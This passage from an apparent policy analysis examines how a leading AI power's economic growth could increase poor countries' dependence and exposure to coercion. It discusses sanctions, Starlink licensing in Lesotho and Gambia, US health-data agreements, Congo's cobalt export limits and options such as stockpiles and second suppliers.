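The evidence so far is mildly reassuring for poor countries. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced jobs much more in high-income countries than elsewhere, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, though this growth may have other causes. UNDP reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5 percent in recent years. This suggests that AI is closing off some entry-level jobs, but the figure alone does not prove the cause.

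The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The expected benefits differ less between the two groups. MyJoyOnline reports from the same research that AI could make workers noticeably more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies and 18.7 percent in advanced ones.

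The jobs AI puts at risk in a poor country are often among its best. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* describes a study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank. Dawn reports that the study found that the exposed jobs in poorer countries include many formal service jobs, and that the people in them are usually online already, so AI could displace them quickly. Workers whom AI could help often lack a reliable connection. A country could therefore lose jobs such as bank clerk before its farmers get better advice from AI.

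These figures concern generative AI, which mostly does office work. Robots that can build, clean and drive are a bigger threat to a country with little digital technology, because its emigrants do such work abroad. Tajikistan could lose much of its remittance income if robots replaced construction workers in Moscow, even if it imported no robots itself. No such loss has shown up yet, and the outcome depends on how soon AI can do manual work cheaply.

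#### Minerals

Data centers need copper, gallium and other metals, and developing countries mine several of them. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers could need more than 10 percent of today's gallium supply by 2030. Almost all gallium now comes from China, so rising demand for it would do little for poor countries, but those that mine copper could do well.

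A mining boom raises income more reliably than employment, and it can deepen dependence on whoever buys the ore, as with the Democratic Republic of the Congo's sales to China. Minerals could also give a country bargaining power, but only if the leading AI country cannot easily find the ore elsewhere.

#### Imports

If AI makes medicines, solar pumps and machinery cheaper, a country that uses no AI benefits too. The gain could outweigh the damage to its exports. Suppose a country exports $1 billion of goods a year, imports $1.5 billion, and covers the $500 million gap with aid and remittances. If its export earnings fall by 30 percent and its import prices by 20 percent, it earns $700 million and pays $1.2 billion for the same imports. Aid and remittances still cover the gap, so the country can buy as much as before. If import prices fall by only 10 percent, the gap grows to $650 million,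 and the country has to find another $150 million or buy less.

Cheap imports may still put local tailors and millers out of business, and more of those imports may come from the leader. A country whose last pump factory has closed is better off while imported pumps keep coming but worse off if they stop, as Hirschman argued about good terms of trade.

### Countries with little to export

Leicht argues that AI can disrupt a country without reaching it, because "it's enough for it to reach your rivals and adversaries." Companies that use AI well will sell more cheaply and push down the prices every other exporter can charge. He expects countries without frontier AI to keep growing, but with a shrinking share of the world's wealth and little say in world affairs.

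His argument assumes that AI will keep advancing, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that AI will transform the economy. He writes mainly about middle powers, countries such as Germany and Japan that have advanced economies but no frontier AI. They could waste their strengths by closing off their markets and building second-rate AI of their own. He thinks poorer countries have a harder task in many ways but usually lack strategic assets that they could misuse so badly.

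The mechanism still applies to them, but the size of the loss depends on how much they export. Afghanistan's exports are worth roughly 9 percent of GDP, so if competition halved them, the country would lose sales worth about 4 percent of GDP. A garment exporter that sold 60 percent of its GDP abroad would lose 30 percent, less whatever it saved on imported cloth. Counting only exports, many of the least digital countries have much less to lose than Vietnam or Germany.

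However, exports can be important even when they are a small share of GDP, because they bring in the dollars that pay for fuel. Afghanistan also receives more from remittances than from exports, so robots that replace migrant workers on Iranian building sites may be a bigger danger to Afghan households than robots in foreign factories. A country that has never had a garment industry may no longer be able to start one. That would be a serious loss of future income, but it would not give the leading power anything to withhold.

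### Falling behind and becoming dependent

Suppose the leader's income per person grows tenfold while a poor country's grows by a fifth. The ratio between their incomes grows more than eightfold. But if breaking with the leader would cost the poor country 3 percent of its income both before and after this growth, the country is no more dependent than it was. Relative decline matters for prestige, migration and military strength, but it makes the country more dependent only if the country comes to rely more on the leader or loses its alternatives.

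In the World Bank's growth scenarios, AI could make the 2030s the strongest decade for world growth since the 1970s, while developing economies that adopt little of it fall further behind other economies, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. The 24 poorest economies would probably be among those falling behind, because they have less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's data-center capacity (Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026).

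An assessor can estimate the change in dependence by varying the leader's share of what the country buys. The example below applies Clayton and colleagues' loss formula to the invented country used earlier, whose producers buy 30 percent of their finance and goods abroad. The shares are illustrative assumptions.

| Scenario | Coalition's share of foreign finance | Coalition's share of foreign goods | Loss from a cut-off, as a share of income |
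|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 90% | 10% | 4.0% |
| The lead fades | 80% | 10% | 2.9% |
| The lead persists | 90% | 20% | 4.4% |
| The lead compounds | 95% | 50% | 6.7% |

The loss rises by two thirds if the lead compounds, even though the country still uses no AI. The assessor has to adjust exports and remittances separately, and both may well have shrunk already in a compounding scenario. A country that has stopped selling shirts to the leader can't lose that market again, so its dependence through exports falls, but only because it has become poorer.

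#### How the leader's growth affects bargaining

As the leader grows richer, applying pressure costs it a smaller share of its output. If a small country supplies 0.05 percent of the leader's imports and those imports grow tenfold, the same trade falls to 0.005 percent, and the leader would hardly notice an embargo. The leader could also afford to pay others to join in. A neighbor that earns $50 million a year from selling diesel to the small country might stop for $100 million, a trivial sum for the leader. An assessor should therefore treat the neighbor's cooperation with the leader as more likely in a compounding scenario. A half-automated occupation might cost $200 billion a year, which is about 0.7 percent of American output now and would be 0.07 percent if output grew tenfold.

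But the leader may also want less money from the country. It could extract at most 6.7 percent of the invented country's income by threatening a cut-off, or $335 million a year from a $5 billion economy. The leader's government would be rich enough to have little reason to pursue that sum. It might still want a military base, a vote at the UN or a mine, so an assessor should list what the country has that the leader could not easily buy elsewhere.

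Davidson's argument suggests that the leader's need for other countries could rise before it falls. While AI is cheap and robots are scarce, the leader would have plenty of cognitive work to sell and would need other countries' workers, factories and raw materials. That would help Germany most, but it could also raise demand for copper and perhaps for manual labor in poorer countries. Once robots could do the manual work, labor would lose its bargaining value, though ore and location would keep theirs for longer.

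A leader that needs nothing from a country also has less reason to keep helping it. Aid was worth about 12 percent of Afghanistan's GDP in 2025, and a donor could let such aid lapse through lack of interest. The country would lose as much as if the donor had cut the aid to punish it, but there would be no demand it could meet to get the aid back.

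## Judging whether the leverage would be used

A leading power could badly hurt many more countries than it threatens. Since the United States is the stronger side in every simulated break in trade with another country, its strength alone cannot explain why it pressures some countries and not others. Bhattathiripad and Veetil compared the countries that the United States and China had targeted with the two powers' other partners, and found that neither power concentrated on the countries over which its advantage was greatest. A country's exposure therefore shows how much damage a threat could do, but an assessor needs other evidence to judge whether a threat is likely.

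### What the leader wants and what pressure would cost

Anyone assessing what the leader might want should look beyond minerals, military bases and UN votes. In 2025 and 2026, American officials also talked with poor countries about satellite internet licenses, disease samples and accepting deportees.

Pressure costs the leader some trade, and it may annoy allies or frighten other countries into reducing their own ties. Suppose the leader carries out its threat whenever the target refuses. If $v$ is the value of the concession, $c$ is the cost of the cut-off to the leader and $p$ is the chance that the target gives in, the threat pays on average when

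$$p\,v>(1-p)\,c\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{v+c}$$

Suppose a leader threatens to cut off a country unless it grants a concession worth $100 million to the leader. If carrying out the cut-off after a refusal would cost the leader $25 million, the threat is worth making only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If the cut-off would cost only $1 million, a 1 percent chance is enough. Cutting off a small country costs the leader little, so it may make the threat even when it expects a refusal.

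The country may also be unable to give the leader what it asks for. In April 2025 the United States announced a 50 percent tariff on Lesotho, a kingdom of about 2.3 million people inside South Africa, citing Lesotho's trade surplus. Lesotho sold the United States about $237 million of goods a year. Its ministers told the American embassy that a country with an income of about $1,000 a person could not buy much more from the United States, according to a memo that Mother Jones (2025) obtained. They offered other things, including help with peacekeeping in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A country with nothing else to offer may be unable to end the pressure. The Taliban might be in this position over Afghanistan's frozen reserves.

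Deliberate pressure is most likely when the leader wants something specific, the country can supply it, and a cut-off would do the leader little harm. An assessor should check these conditions for each channel, because the leader may find it easy to cut aid but harmful to its own interests to close a port that its companies use.

### Who imposes sanctions, and how often they work

Bhattathiripad and Veetil tested their measure of power on 45 decisions to restrict trade in goods between 1998 and 2022. Nine were retaliation and 36 started a dispute. In 32 of those 36, the side that started the dispute was the stronger one, meaning that it stood to lose a smaller share of its economy than the other side. They found the same in 170 of 185 episodes from the Global Sanctions Data Base, an academic record of sanctions.

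Sanctions are also concentrated among very unequal pairs of countries. In 31 percent of all pairs, one side would lose at least nine times as large a share of its economy as the other. These pairs account for 71 percent of the episodes in which the stronger side imposed sanctions. A large advantage seems to be nearly a precondition for sanctions, but the United States and China have one over almost every other country.

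The four exceptions all followed a territorial or other political shock. In two, the sides were almost equal. In the other two, India acted against China in 2020 and Pakistan against India in 2019. Weaker states do sometimes hit back once a dispute has begun, and they carried out six of the nine retaliations. The 45 decisions involve only the 80 economies in the OECD tables, so they provide no direct evidence about Somalia or South Sudan.

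Sanctions often fail even when the stronger side imposes them. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34 percent of 204 cases since 1914. The rate was 51 percent when the goal was a modest change of policy and 31 percent when it was regime change. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

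Both counts probably miss many successes, because a government that gives in to a threat never appears on a list of imposed sanctions. Daniel Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). A demand for an internet license or a data agreement is also modest compared with most demands in these records, so a small country may be more likely to accept it. Even sanctions that fail to change a government's policy may leave its people without fuel or medicine.

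### Influence without a threat

The World Bank takes the argument about hidden threats further in *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of its *World Development Report 2026*. It argues that a country's dependence on another for trade, security and finance can shape which technology it chooses, even if nobody makes a threat. For example, a minister choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier may consider where the country sells its exports.

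#### Genetically modified crops

The World Bank compares countries' choices about AI with those they made about genetically modified crops from the late 1990s. The United States grew and exported these crops, while the European Union was wary of them. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms as a precaution. States with closer ties to the EU were more likely to ratify it early, and those closer to the United States ratified it later or not at all.

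Zambia shows how this could affect a very poor country. During a food shortage in 2002, it refused American maize that might have been genetically modified. Its government cited health risks, but officials also feared losing farm exports to Europe. The general pattern may have other explanations. Governments with close European ties may have heard more from European scientists or shared European voters' doubts about modified food.

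#### The Pax Silica Declaration

The World Bank's evidence on AI comes from Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025. The World Bank examined 14 signatories besides the United States and found that they tend to rely on the United States for defense and trade, while it relies less on them as export markets.

This evidence is weak. The World Bank counts a country as having defense ties if it gives American forces access to a base, or has a defense pact or a framework agreement on defense cooperation with the United States. Many countries that did not sign would also qualify, and the chapter does not compare them with those that did. The World Bank acknowledges that some governments may have joined for the investment. Of the 14, only India and the Philippines are developing countries, so the pattern shows little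 about states with few computers and no chip industry.

Pax Silica had grown to 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits them to favor growth over strict AI regulation. A government with little AI to regulate could sign it as a gesture of goodwill and give up almost nothing immediately.

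The initiative may matter more to a low-digital country through its suppliers. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It reaffirms that they should cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The signatories include India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which many poor countries might hope to use for medicines, finance or informal payments if the American coalition cut them off. The declaration does not oblige these suppliers to join a cut-off of food or fuel, but an assessor should be less confident that they would stay out.

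### Tariffs and Starlink licenses

The United States can also use leverage in other areas to bring a country with little digital technology into its digital networks. The best-documented cases involve Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk was also a senior adviser to President Trump in early 2025.

#### Lesotho

Days after the tariff announcement, Lesotho's ministers told the American embassy that they were about to license Starlink. They also discussed buying American wheat and said they would consider accepting deportees from other countries. House Oversight Democrats (2025) quote a State Department memo saying Lesotho hoped the license would show "goodwill and intent to welcome U.S. businesses." According to ProPublica, embassy staff had already spent weeks helping Starlink get the license.

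Lesotho's government denied any bargain. Its foreign minister said the license and the tariff talks "should not be conflated", The Namibian reported. The regulator noted that Starlink had applied in April 2024, a year before the tariff. But it issued the ten-year license hours after the government denied speeding up the process, according to AFP's *Lesotho grants license to Musk's Starlink*.

The documents show that Lesotho hoped to please Washington and that American diplomats wanted the license, but they do not show an explicit offer of lower tariffs in return. Trump had already cut the rate to 10 percent for 90 days, as he did for most countries, so the license was not the reason for that cut. In August 2025 the United States set Lesotho's tariff at 15 percent, the same as for Namibia, which had not licensed Starlink. Lesotho therefore seems to have gained little from granting the license,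 and its case fits quite well with the World Bank's account of influence without a threat.

#### Gambia

ProPublica found more direct pressure in Gambia. In February 2025 the American ambassador asked the communications minister to approve Starlink. At the same meeting she listed American aid to Gambia and mentioned that some of it, including a $25 million electricity project, was under review. The minister's deputy took this as a veiled threat. In March, after talks between the minister and Starlink broke down, the ambassador wrote to Gambia's president asking him to "facilitate the necessary approvals".

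The State Department replied that any patriotic American should want an American company to succeed, especially against Chinese competitors. The White House said Musk had nothing to do with Starlink's deals. Some of this was ordinary commercial diplomacy, since the same ambassador had helped Starlink under President Biden, when the company objected to an $85,000 license fee. The difference seems to be that Gambian officials now had reason to fear for their aid.

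The minister was still refusing in May 2025. But by October, TeleGeography listed Gambia among the countries where Starlink planned to launch that year, so his resistance may not have lasted.

#### How a license could create dependence

A Starlink license may give remote clinics and schools their first usable connection. It does not by itself make a country dependent, but the country could become dependent if local internet companies lost their customers and closed. Gambian critics feared this, partly because the telecom sector provides at least a fifth of the country's tax revenue. They also worried that Starlink would raise its prices once it had no rivals.

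Somalia and Chad are among at least five African countries that licensed Starlink in the months after Trump's election. An assessor who has classed such a country as having little digital technology should check again within a year or two, especially if banks or ministries have begun to use Starlink.

### Health aid, data and minerals

After closing its main aid agency in 2025, the United States began negotiating separate health agreements with individual countries. By May 2026 it had signed about 30, many of them in Africa, according to AP (2026). Under these agreements, American funding declines over time and the partner government pays more. The US government says the agreements will reduce dependence on donors and help it track epidemics.

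At least nine African governments also agreed to send health data and disease samples within five days of an American request. The United States may pass them to up to ten American organizations that develop tests and treatments. *Zambia Will Sign $3.6 Billion Health Plan With US* (Zimba and Imray, 2026) reports that a country that supplied a sample would have to pay for any resulting treatment and would get it only after American needs had been met. According to JURIST's *HRW*, in seven agreements that Human Rights Watch reviewed, a government that breaks the sharing terms and does not fix the breach faces a change in its funding.

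Several governments objected, with different results:

| Country | Response to the American terms | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Rejected a $367 million package in February 2026 | The United States ended all its health aid in September |
| Namibia | Rejected some of the data clauses, according to local media | In September the United States said it would phase out HIV funding, but neither government publicly linked this to the dispute |
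| Ghana | Rejected the deal over access to health data | Its president was still criticizing the terms in September |
| Kenya | Signed a $2.5 billion deal in December 2025 | A court challenge under its data protection laws had put the deal on hold by May |
| Lesotho | Bargained | A draft gave the United States 25 years of access, and the final deal gave it five |
| Zambia | Held out for ten months | Signed in October 2026 after the United States dropped the data and sample clauses |

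Zambia succeeded, but accounts differ on whether the United States linked the health money to copper. In February Africanews (2026) reported that the United States had tied the money to a compact on access to copper and cobalt. Zambia's foreign minister made a similar accusation in May, which the American ambassador called "absolutely and patently false." In October the health minister said the health agreement had never mentioned minerals. Both ministers may be right if American officials raised minerals in separate talks.

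The United States will give Zambia $1.52 billion in health funding over five years, rather than the $2 billion reported earlier (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*, 2026). Zambian officials say the two countries will negotiate over minerals separately. Zambia, Africa's second-largest copper producer, got better terms than its neighbors, according to Motsoeneng (*Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, 2026). The World Bank doubts that raw materials give poor countries much bargaining power unless they can also process them. Copper may have helped Zambia, but Zimbabwe has large deposits of lithium and platinum and still lost its aid.

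These cases show that a poor country can refuse or bargain, and that refusal can be expensive. Zimbabwe's lost package was small compared with its economy, but the harm may fall on people who need HIV treatment. Munga and Rosero describe the Kenyan case as an early test of the American approach. Kenya's courts gave opponents a way to stop the deal without requiring the president to defy Washington. A data protection law may therefore be useful even in a country with little data to protect.

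Compliance could also make a country more digital. A clinic that keeps its records on paper would struggle to send data abroad within five days, so the government would probably need to install computers and connect its laboratories. Better records could improve care, but the country would have to maintain the new systems and pay for more of them itself as American funding fell.

### Why a leader might hold back

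#### The benefits of restraint

A leader that demands too much of its partners may drive them away. Clayton and colleagues show this with a model of payment systems. Each country can use the leader's system, which works better when more countries join, or build its own. Countries make this choice before the leader announces its demands.

Suppose a country's banks would earn $100 million with access to the leader's system and $70 million without it. Once the banks depend on it, an unrestrained leader can demand the whole $30 million difference. The country then gains nothing by joining, and it neglects its own system. In the simplest version of the model, every country expects this and doesn't join, so the leader collects nothing.

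Now suppose the leader can bind itself to take only 10 percent of the banks' $100 million in earnings. It collects $10 million, the banks keep $90 million, and the country has good reason to join. Both sides do better than they would without the promise. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the IMF can help a leader make such promises believable.

Under the model, a low-digital country has less reason than a large one to expect restraint. A leader has most reason to treat a country gently if that country could otherwise build or join another system. A state with two commercial banks and no rival patron can do neither. It gets some protection if larger countries might leave the leader's system over how it is treated, but that protection fails if they don't notice or if they assume that they would fare better.

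The promise can also fail. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China and the United States may have become less committed to the old rules, since Presidents Xi and Trump have used economic threats far more than their predecessors did. If AI made the leading power so productive that it no longer needed other countries to use its systems, it would lose much of its remaining reason for restraint.

#### The limits of being overlooked

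A small country's hope that a great power will not bother with it is often reasonable. A president has little time to spend on a state with few minerals, no strategic port and a tiny market, and an embassy with a handful of staff can pursue only a few demands.

Lesotho shows one way this protection can fail. Trump told Congress that it was a country "nobody has ever heard of". A month later, his administration announced tariffs on dozens of countries, calculated mainly by dividing the American trade deficit with each country by American imports from it and halving the result. Lesotho sold far more to the United States than it bought, so it got one of the highest rates without anyone singling it out. Lesotho's government feared that more than 12,000 people would lose their jobs.

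In Gambia, a company's interests drew American officials' attention to a market of 2.7 million people. A mineral discovery or a Chinese naval visit could draw attention to other small countries. AI could also make it much easier to keep track of them. A foreign ministry with too few analysts to assign one to each poor country could use software to list what each one owns, whom it trades with and which threat against it would do the least harm to the ministry's own country.

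## Choosing how to reduce exposure

A small country cannot count on being overlooked, so its government needs to prepare ways to limit the damage from a cut-off before anyone threatens one. The table lists six options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive for a small importer. The times are judgments, and a state with a large mine or a reliable neighbor might order the options differently.

| Option | Channel it helps most | Time to take effect | How it usually fails |
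|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks of essentials | Supplies | Weeks to a year | They run out, expire or disappear |
| A second supplier | Payments and supplies | Months to two years | It belongs to the same coalition, or refuses business in a crisis |
| Regional pooling | Medicines, fuel and reserves | Two to ten years | One shock hits every member, or a member keeps the goods |
| Bargaining with minerals or data | Aid and market access | Months to use, many years to build processing plants | Buyers find substitutes |
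| A rival patron | Arms, finance and protection | Years | The patron stays out, or makes demands of its own |
| Isolation | Trade and payments, by giving them up | Days to impose, years to adapt to | The country causes the loss it feared |

### Stocks of essentials

Stockpiles are usually the best first purchase because they help in any interruption, whether the cause is a foreign government, a war or a landslide. Suppose the invented country has an economy of $5 billion and spends 3 percent of that, $150 million a year, on diesel. Two months' supply would cost $25 million. If interest, tanks and leakage add 15 percent of that sum each year, keeping the stockpile costs a little under $4 million a year. A two-month shortage that stopped a tenth of the economy would cost about $83 million, so the stockpile pays for itself if such shortages are likely to happen more often than about once every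 22 years. After the events of 2026, most countries that buy fuel from the Gulf would probably expect one sooner than that.

The stock has to last until goods arrive by the slowest likely route, which for food aid to Afghanistan took 75 days instead of the usual ten. Some goods are hard to store. Insulin expires and must be kept cold, so a hospital that stocks it must use the oldest first and store fuel for its generator.

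Governments sometimes empty their stores at the wrong moment. Malawi sold almost all its grain reserve in 2000 and 2001, partly to repay the loan that had paid for it, and suffered a famine in 2002. Even a well-run store only delays the point at which the country needs another supplier.

### A second supplier

The invented country's biggest weakness is foreign finance, 90 percent of which comes from the coalition. The table below applies the loss formula again with smaller coalition shares, assuming that a single rival power supplies the rest. It shows the loss if the coalition withdraws and the loss if the rival does. Losses are in log points of producers' profits and cover finance only.

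| Coalition's share of foreign finance | Loss if the coalition withdraws | Loss if the rival withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 13.4 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 19.8 |

Cutting the dominant power's share of the country's foreign finance from 90 to 80 percent saves 6.4 log points, while cutting it from 80 to 70 saves 3.6. The first step helps most because it doubles the foreign finance that would remain after a cut-off, from 10 to 20 percent of the usual supply, and the next step raises it by half. Either step gives the rival little power over the country.

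Including the loss from goods, a cut-off would cost the country 4.0 percent of its income before either step, 2.9 percent after the first step and 2.3 percent after the second. In a $5 billion economy, the first step saves about $53 million for each year of a cut-off.

The first step is cheap because it moves little money. In the simplest version of the model, the country's producers spend $4 billion a year, and moving a tenth of their foreign finance to a new supplier would shift $6 million of that. Even if the new supplier charged twice as much, the extra cost would be $6 million a year, which is worth paying if the chance of being cut off in any given year is above about 11 percent. If the new supplier charged only a tenth more, a 1 percent chance would be enough.

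Replacing all of the coalition's goods would achieve much less, saving only 2.4 log points even though the country would have to move 19 times as much spending. Clayton and colleagues show more generally that when a leader controls nearly all of a country's foreign finance, the country can greatly reduce the leader's power by moving a dollar from the leader's banks to the leader's goods. The country can therefore become safer without buying less from the leader.

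The gain depends on how hard finance is to replace. With the easier switching values tested earlier (3 and 1.5), the financial loss falls from 5.6 log points to 4.2 and then 3.2, so the first step reduces it by only 1.4. The formula also assumes that the new supplier could take on much more business in a crisis without raising its prices. A small regional bank that normally handles a tenth of a country's payments might not be able to handle the rest.

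Adding a second supplier inside the coalition does not reduce the calculated loss. If the country moves a tenth of its payments from a bank in New York to one in Frankfurt, the coalition's share is still 90 percent and the loss is still 19.8 log points. The new account would help if the New York bank failed, or if the United States acted without Europe. An assessor should ask whether a new supplier would be able and willing to keep serving the country after the coalition told it to stop.

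### Regional pooling

Neighboring countries can save money by sharing stocks. Suppose five countries of the same size each want two months of diesel in reserve. If they store it separately, they need ten months of one country's supply in total. If no more than two are likely to lose their fuel at once, a shared store needs only four months' worth, which cuts the cost by 60 percent. But if all five lose their supplies together, as they might when a strait closes, each gets 24 days of diesel instead of 60.

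Joint buying can also lower prices. Small states in the eastern Caribbean have bought medicines together since the 1980s. In a model by Clayton and colleagues, every country that builds its own alternative loses the advantages of a large network, and governments that act separately give up too much of the gain from trade. This implies that a shared payment system is better than several national ones. A regional system would keep some of the advantages of scale, but it takes years to agree on, and each member must trust the others with its money.

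A country that trusts its partners to release shared supplies may be let down when it needs them most. In spring 2021 India held back most of its COVID-19 vaccine exports as its own cases surged, and poor countries that relied on a shared international purchasing scheme had to wait. A landlocked country should therefore keep its share of any common stock on its own territory.

Pooling may be most useful in negotiations, where countries can act together without sharing a warehouse. If the African governments that accepted the data and sample clauses in their health agreements with the United States had refused them together, each would have taken a smaller risk than Zambia did by refusing alone.

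### Bargaining with minerals

The World Bank argues in *AI's Political Impact* that extracting raw materials rarely gives a developing country bargaining power unless it can also process them. Most developing countries cannot, and some known deposits would cost too much to mine. Cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a good test of this claim because hardly any other country dominates a mineral so completely.

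#### What the cobalt restrictions achieved

In 2024, Congo produced 74.5 percent of the world's cobalt, a metal used in rechargeable batteries, according to S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025). In February 2025, with the price at a nine-year low, the government stopped all exports. In October it replaced the ban with a quota of 96,600 metric tons a year for 2026 and 2027, just under half of its 2024 output. Limiting exports to that amount removes almost 39 percent of the world's 2024 supply. A country that produced 5 percent of the world's cobalt would remove only 2.5 percent by halving its output.

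In response, the price of cobalt metal rose from about $21,000 a ton in early 2025 to $56,414 at the start of 2026, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026). China's imports of Congolese cobalt hydroxide, the partly processed form that Congo mainly exports, fell 87 percent between May and October 2025. Bénin Web TV's *RDC : les quotas congolais maintiennent le marché du cobalt sous tension* (2026) reported that Chinese stocks at the end of January 2026 would have lasted no more than three months. Congo had power over the market even though it refined little cobalt itself.

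The Democratic Republic of Congo could not keep the price of cobalt up. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that the price of cobalt hydroxide more than quadrupled, peaked in April and then fell by almost half. In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) described buyers in China as gaining bargaining power because a surge of Congolese shipments was on its way to them. On November 30 the government banned exports again, with a review due after four months.

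The gain in revenue is uncertain. Congo shipped 61,441 tons in the first nine months of 2026, against more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. To earn as much from the smaller amount, it needed a price about 2.4 times as high. The price quadrupled and then nearly halved, which left it a little over twice its starting level, so by November Congo was probably close to breaking even. It can still sell the cobalt it held back, but perhaps for less. Semafor's *DR Congo's cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026) argues more optimistically that the quotas worked as intended, and cites a forecast that Congo's export value will be about 24 percent higher in 2027 than in 2024.

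#### How the leverage weakens

High cobalt prices encourage other producers. S&P Global reports that Indonesia's output could rise from about 38,000 tons in 2025 to 67,000 in 2027. High prices also make recycling and cobalt-free batteries more attractive. An industry body quoted by Bénin Web TV warned that demand could collapse by 2027.

Mining companies also adjusted, with Glencore cutting its cobalt output by 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and mining more copper instead. China's CMOC planned to produce up to 120,000 tons with an export quota of only 31,200, according to Semafor, so it may have a large stockpile to sell when the rules loosen. A mining analyst told Semafor that the restrictions affect large, law-abiding companies more than the many small miners whose cobalt can be smuggled out.

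According to Investing News Network, China refines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, and Chinese companies are Congo's largest exporters. Congo cannot put much pressure on China by selling its cobalt hydroxide elsewhere, because most other buyers would have to send it to Chinese refineries. This supports the World Bank's point about processing. Congo's government seems to agree, since it banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates in June 2026 to encourage processing at home, as ABC Color's *La RDC activa la suspensión de exportaciones de cobalto* (2026) reports.

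Congo used its export bans to raise the price of cobalt, which is easier than making a great power change its policy. The closest it has come to a political bargain is the partnership it signed with the United States in December 2025. The agreement gives American investors the first chance to bid on designated mineral projects and promotes investment in mining and infrastructure, according to the Associated Press's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). American buyers could reduce Congo's heavy dependence on China, but they would also give the country most likely to dominate AI a larger role in Congo's most important industry.

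The World Bank's claim therefore needs a small correction, because a country that mines most of the world's supply of a mineral can move its price for a year or so without a refinery. Few poor countries are in that position, and some that try to move prices may have to back down. Zimbabwe, Africa's largest lithium producer, banned lithium exports in early 2026 and gave Chinese companies special quotas about two months later, according to Semafor.

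### Bargaining with data

AI developers want data, and many poor countries have data that nobody has used for training. But the World Bank points out that these data are usually scattered among government agencies and informal systems, and split among dozens or hundreds of languages. Each collection may be too small to justify building a specialized model. A country with little digital technology has even less to offer, since much of its data is on paper.

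Health data and disease samples are an exception. A new virus can appear in a country with hardly any computers, and a drug company cannot get the first samples anywhere else. The United States asked for such access in its health agreements, which suggests the access has some value. But a government that withholds samples during an epidemic could delay a treatment for its own people.

### A rival patron

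A rival great power can provide several kinds of support at once, including weapons, loans, a payment route and a veto at the UN. The first weapons may arrive within months, but the country may need years to retrain its army to use them and to learn whether the patron will fight for it. Russia failed to save its partners in Syria, Venezuela and Iran, so a country can't be sure that its patron will defend it.

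If the invented country moved almost all its foreign finance to the rival, the coalition could do it little economic harm, but the rival could then cause the full loss of 19.8 log points (last row of the finance table). A country that gets 10 to 30 percent of its finance from a rival has much more freedom than one that changes sides completely.

A patron also expects something in return for its help, as Mali's mining concessions to Russia suggest, and the leading power may punish a country for accepting that help. A patron's protection becomes less valuable if the leading power's AI advantage compounds, so a country should avoid signing a 30-year base or port agreement in exchange for protection that may be obsolete in ten years.

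### Isolation and the case of North Korea

North Korea is a rare modern example of near-total isolation. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that only a very small number of high-ranking officials are allowed to use the internet. In early 2020, the government sealed the borders against COVID-19.

#### Trade during the border closure

North Korea's trade fell from $3.24 billion in 2019 to $863 million in 2020 (The Korea Times, *North Korea's trade down 73.4 percent in 2020*, 2021). Its trade with China was only $1.27 million in November 2020 (The Asia Business Daily, *Frozen North Korea-China Trade... Record Low for Two Consecutive Months*). Total trade fell again in 2021, to $713 million (The Korea Times, *North Korea trade sinks 17.3% in 2021 on sanctions, pandemic*, 2022). The country still bought $379 million of crude oil and oil products that year, 60 percent of its $631 million of imports.

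The closure did not make North Korea less reliant on China. China's share of its trade rose from 88 percent in 2020 to 96 percent in 2021 and 98 percent in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). North Korea imported $2.66 billion of goods in 2025 and exported only $469 million. Its government chose to go back to trading, and The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) reports that trade with China was worth $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, close to the total for all of 2019.

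The closure harmed ordinary people. Human Rights Watch interviewed traders and people who had escaped, and studied satellite images of the new border fences. It found that the government's crackdown on informal trade had cut off most people's incomes and made food and medicine scarcer. UN experts said in 2023 that some people were starving. Outsiders cannot count the victims or tell how much of the hunger came from isolation rather than from UN sanctions and the government's neglect.

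#### Nuclear weapons and stolen money

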